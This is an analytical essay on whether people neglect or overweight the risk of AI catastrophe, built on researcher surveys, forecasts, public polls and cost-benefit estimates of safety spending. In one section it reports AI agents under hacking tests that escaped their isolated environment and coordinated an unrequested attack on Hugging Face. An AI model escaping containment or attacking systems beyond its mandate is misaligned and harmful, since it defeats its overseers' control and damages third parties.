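Someone who follows the maximin rule may support the same precautions whether their best guess at the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. In a survey, their answers would look like those of someone who neglects probability out of fear. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking about a case in which the probability is firmly known, first at 1% and then at 10%. Someone who used the rule only because the probability was unknown should support more protection at 10%, while someone moved mainly by fear should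 respond much the same to both.

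## Whether AI catastrophe is neglected or overweighted

AI researchers disagree so much about the chance of an AI catastrophe that this alone could lead them to disagree about what to do. Finding out whether people also give the risk too much or too little weight requires knowing both what each person believes and what they would give up for protection. Some large surveys ask about both, but news reports of them give separate totals for each question.

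### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

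The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, the 1,489 answers averaged 18.2%.

| Stated chance of catastrophe | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% |
| From 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 26% |

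These figures could come from one group with a range of views rather than two camps. A beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fits them well with parameters 0.5 and 2.25. It has the same average of 18.2% and puts 51% of answers at 10% or more and 28% at 25% or more. The curve falls steadily from a single peak at zero. It puts about 16% of answers below 1%. If many more of the actual answers were below 1%, that would suggest a separate group who dismiss the risk.

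But a three-row table can't rule out clusters at 0% or 50% either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the main question in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

Round numbers can also exaggerate changes in opinion. The median doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 5% to 10%, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If many people answer either 5% or 10% and few answer anything in between, a small shift in opinion can double the median.

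The wording of AI Impacts' question also affected the 2023 results. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that the share of researchers who put the chance of catastrophe above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%.

Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The paper on the 2023 survey, by Korzekwa and co-authors, reports similar response rates across most of the groups that AI Impacts could identify in advance. But AI Impacts couldn't identify worried researchers this way, so it couldn't check whether they responded more often. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

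Selection can strongly affect survey estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

Even if researchers' beliefs did have two peaks, researchers could still all weigh the risk in the same way. Suppose that half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and half at 30%, and that a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk. At $10 million per expected death, the programme is worth $1,000 to someone in the first half and $300,000 to someone in the second. The amounts they were willing to pay would have two peaks far apart, although everyone gave their own belief the right weight.

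### What forecasters and the public believe

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave lower figures for a narrower kind of disaster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the world's population dying within five years. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this definition excludes outcomes in which humans lose power but nobody dies. The table shows the median expert's forecasts from May and June 2026.

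| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The lowest of these figures, 0.08% by 2030, is about 1 in 5,600 a year, still above the threshold of concern for most of the Dutch homeowners in Robinson and Botzen's survey.

Splitting AI risk into many parts seems to produce much higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi study, where experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, at 10% or more. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more.

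The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a less deadly event, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The 18 risks overlap, since one cyberattack could fall under several of them, so 85% is too high for the combined risk. Still, the gap between 16% and 85% is what one would expect if people judge an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen, as Fox argued about hospital insurance.

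The public often sounds more alarmed than experts, but this depends on the question. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, the public's median answer was 35%, compared with 62% for experts.

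Any event that ended humanity would also kill more than 50 people, so the two results are hard to reconcile if "somewhat likely" means a better-than-even chance. The samples differed, and some people may expect humanity to end after 2050. A simpler explanation is that many people say "somewhat likely" about anything they take seriously. If so, polls with verbal answers can't show whether the public overestimates the risk.

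A later poll, which the research firm Public First ran for Politico in mid-September 2026, gave 2,064 American adults more degrees of risk to choose from. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The other 37% saw less risk or weren't sure.

Public First asked the same question in five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives an average of 12% answering "almost certain" across all six countries, so the average outside the United States was about 11%. Between 22% and 33% of people in each country saw a very low risk or none. Beliefs therefore range from little or no risk to near certainty, but the answer categories are too broad to show whether there is a peak at zero.

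### Whether support follows belief

AI Impacts also asked researchers what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress. Since 51% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, at least 17% must have done so without choosing a slower pace, if the same people answered both questions.

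The threshold view doesn't explain these researchers well, because someone who puts a risk at 10% has noticed it. The researchers may think slowing down wouldn't make AI safer, or that the benefits are worth the danger. They may also favour other precautions, since 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety.

In the Politico poll, 72% of American voters on the left saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI and 58% wanted to pause its development, compared with 61% and 44% on the right. This fits the idea that support for caution rises with belief in the risk. However, the two groups also disagree about regulation in general, and group averages can't show how support changes as one person's estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 10%.

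Concern about AI has also become more political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had seen the same advances in AI, so part of the change must come from what they read, whom they trust or which party talks about the danger.

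Poll support for an AI pause depends heavily on the options offered. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. In the Politico poll, only 48% chose a pause over continuing development for the sake of AI's benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

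Few of these questions involve a trade-off. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a survey by King's College London in which two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. According to Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, many people in several of the countries in the Politico poll said they would let their own country fall behind others for the sake of safer AI, but almost half of Trump voters wanted the United States to stay ahead even if that meant taking risks. Such questions come closer to measuring how much weight people give the risk, but slower development or a lost lead could be a small sacrifice to one person and a large one to another.

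An experiment could do better by varying the probability. Researchers would ask three randomly chosen groups to suppose that experts agreed on a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance of extinction from AI this century. They would then offer a programme that removes a hundredth of the risk, and raise its cost until each person refused. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, the programme is worth $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per person in the three groups. If people followed the 1992 formula for decision weights, the most they would pay would rise less than fivefold from one group to the next. It would hardly rise at all if they neglected probability out of fear. People with a threshold of concern between 0.1% and 1% would pay nothing in the first group and a substantial sum in the second.

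Many participants would doubt the stated figure, so the researchers would also have to ask them what they believed. Repeating the experiment with a less frightening loss of the same monetary value would show whether people respond this way to AI in particular or to all small probabilities.

### Concern after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to an investigation described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If worry drives support for precautions, an incident like this should make concern jump and then fade.

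| Date | Question put to Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March 2026 | Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 55% more harm |
| Mid-September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Late September 2026 | Are you concerned about a threat to human survival? | 73% concerned |

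The percentages rise down the table, but each comes from a different question. Someone may see a moderate risk without thinking it somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity, and may be concerned about a risk they consider smaller still. The last figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

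Concern was growing before the attack. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the March figure, from an earlier Quinnipiac poll, was 11 points higher than a year before. At that rate, the figure would have reached about 60% by September even without the attack. Only a poll result clearly above this trend would show a jump.

The September polls also followed warnings from AI insiders. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) links that week's new high in public anxiety to these warnings. People who became more concerned may have been frightened by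 the agents, persuaded by the insiders, or both.

Data for Progress released its poll the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done most or all of its interviews beforehand. It found more support for a pause than the Politico poll did a week later. The questions were too different for anyone to conclude that the warnings reduced support, but the comparison shows how easily wording can hide the effect of an event.

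AI researchers' views on the pace of development seem to have changed little. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October. Almost 40% thought the most advanced systems should be developed more slowly, compared with the 34% who preferred slower progress in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. With so few respondents, the margin of error is more than nine percentage points, so there may have been no change.

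A lasting rise in concern would not prove that people overreacted. Before July, someone could reasonably doubt that AI agents would cooperate in an attack nobody had asked for, but that doubt became harder to defend afterward. To separate fear from learning, pollsters would have to ask the same people, before and after an incident, how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they support a costly precaution. If support rose while the stated probability stayed the same, fear would be the more likely cause.

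A few weeks of polling in September also can't show whether concern about AI will fade, since demand for flood insurance takes up to a decade to return to its old level after a flood. Further incidents may interrupt any decline.

### What it is worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a benchmark for judging whether society does too little. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

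His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* lists some of the individual results. Recommended spending is 5.9% of GDP if it can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison suggests that Americans will make large sacrifices to avoid a deadly risk. Four per cent of GDP is roughly $3,000 a person, so if the measures had removed the whole risk, they would have cost about $1 million per death prevented. At that rate, though, eliminating a 1% risk is worth about 13% of one year's GDP instead of more than 100%.

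The $10 million figure also comes largely from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. If people give such risks too much weight, the figure is too high, and if they ignore them, it is too low. A calculation that uses the figure to correct for these errors may therefore repeat them.

The answer depends even more on what one believes about AI. The table uses Jones's value for a life and the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2050 to show how much removing the whole risk would be worth to each person, spread over 24 years.

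| AI progress | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Yearly value if a tenth of people die | Yearly value if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | $417 | $4,167 |
| Rapid | 5% | $2,083 | $20,833 |

For the United States, this ranges from about $140 billion to $7 trillion a year. If the available measures can remove only a tenth of the risk, the range falls to between $14 billion and $700 billion.

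Actual spending appears to be far below even the lower of these ranges. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with the help of AI, puts Jones's recommendation at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year and claims in its title that spending falls short more than a thousandfold. That implies spending below $290 million if the author used the lower figure, or below $1.5 billion if the author used the higher one. Even $1.5 billion is about a tenth of the $14 billion at the bottom of the lower range. At Jones's value for a life, someone with the least alarming beliefs in the table could find present spending adequate only if they thought money could remove at most about a hundredth of the risk.

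The totals also depend on what counts as protection. If a company delays a product to make it safer, it gives up revenue that doesn't appear in any safety budget. Spending may also be limited less by money than by a shortage of trained researchers or promising projects. Spending 1% of GDP would equal about 45% of the $650 billion that, as of March 2026, four large technology companies planned to invest in AI infrastructure that year. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, notes that Jones does not claim to know the exact amount.

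### Why insurers' caution says little about buyers

Insurers could cover smaller AI losses, such as the cost of a cyberattack by an AI agent, but excluding them would not be evidence that the public neglects AI risk. One faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day, so AI, like terrorism, could ruin an insurer in a single event. An insurer that doesn't know the probability of such losses has more reason to add a large loading to the premium, set a low limit on claims or refuse the business.

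Buyers may respond to the same uncertainty by wanting more cover, as people did when Schade and colleagues gave them ambiguous probabilities. A company without AI insurance may therefore have wanted it but found none at a reasonable price. Only companies that have a lot to lose and still turn down cover priced close to the expected loss could be neglecting the risk, and even they may think a loss is less likely than the insurer does.

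### The best case for neglect

AI researchers' survey answers provide the strongest evidence of neglect. Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. But when asked about the next 30 years, 83% of all respondents considered false information such as deepfakes a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

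A 10% chance of 8 billion deaths means 800 million expected deaths, so ranking this risk below deepfakes is hard to justify. Ranking it lower resembles behavior in the urn game, in which people preferred to insure against small, likely losses. It also fits Yudkowsky's point that concern grows too slowly with the number of victims. Either explanation could hold even if nobody treats the probability as zero.

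These answers are weaker evidence than they look. A researcher may expect a catastrophe, but not within 30 years, or may use "concern" to mean the problems that AI causes now. The survey of 4,000 also asked an open question, so respondents named only what came to mind first.

People's everyday behaviour is weaker evidence of how seriously they take the risk. SmarterArticles finds it striking that people who expect AI to destroy humanity still use chatbots, which 85% of users in the Yahoo poll found at least somewhat helpful. But giving up a chatbot, like making a small donation, does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a person can sensibly keep using chatbots and vote for strict regulation.

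### The best case for overweighting

Critics can argue that the probabilities have little basis. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the 2023 survey and the complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Good methods can establish what researchers think, but they can't make a forecast of an unprecedented event accurate. If the true risk is far below 10%, a society that acts on 10% will do too much because its estimate is wrong, even if it weighs that estimate correctly.

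The argument that people overweight the risk, in the strict sense, is that they want to eliminate it almost regardless of what they give up. Most of the voters in the Data for Progress poll supported a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would also forgo its possibly enormous benefits. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) calculates that someone with logarithmic utility should accept a one-time chance of human extinction of up to 33% in exchange for much faster economic growth. By that standard, a person who puts the risk at 10% and wants a ban is giving it too much weight.

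But if relative risk aversion is 2 or 3 instead of 1, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe falls to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from further consumption and have a lot to lose by dying. It rises again, to about 25%, if AI would also halve death rates. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% could therefore choose opposite policies, one wanting AI sooner to cure cancer and the other wanting it stopped, without either distorting the probability.
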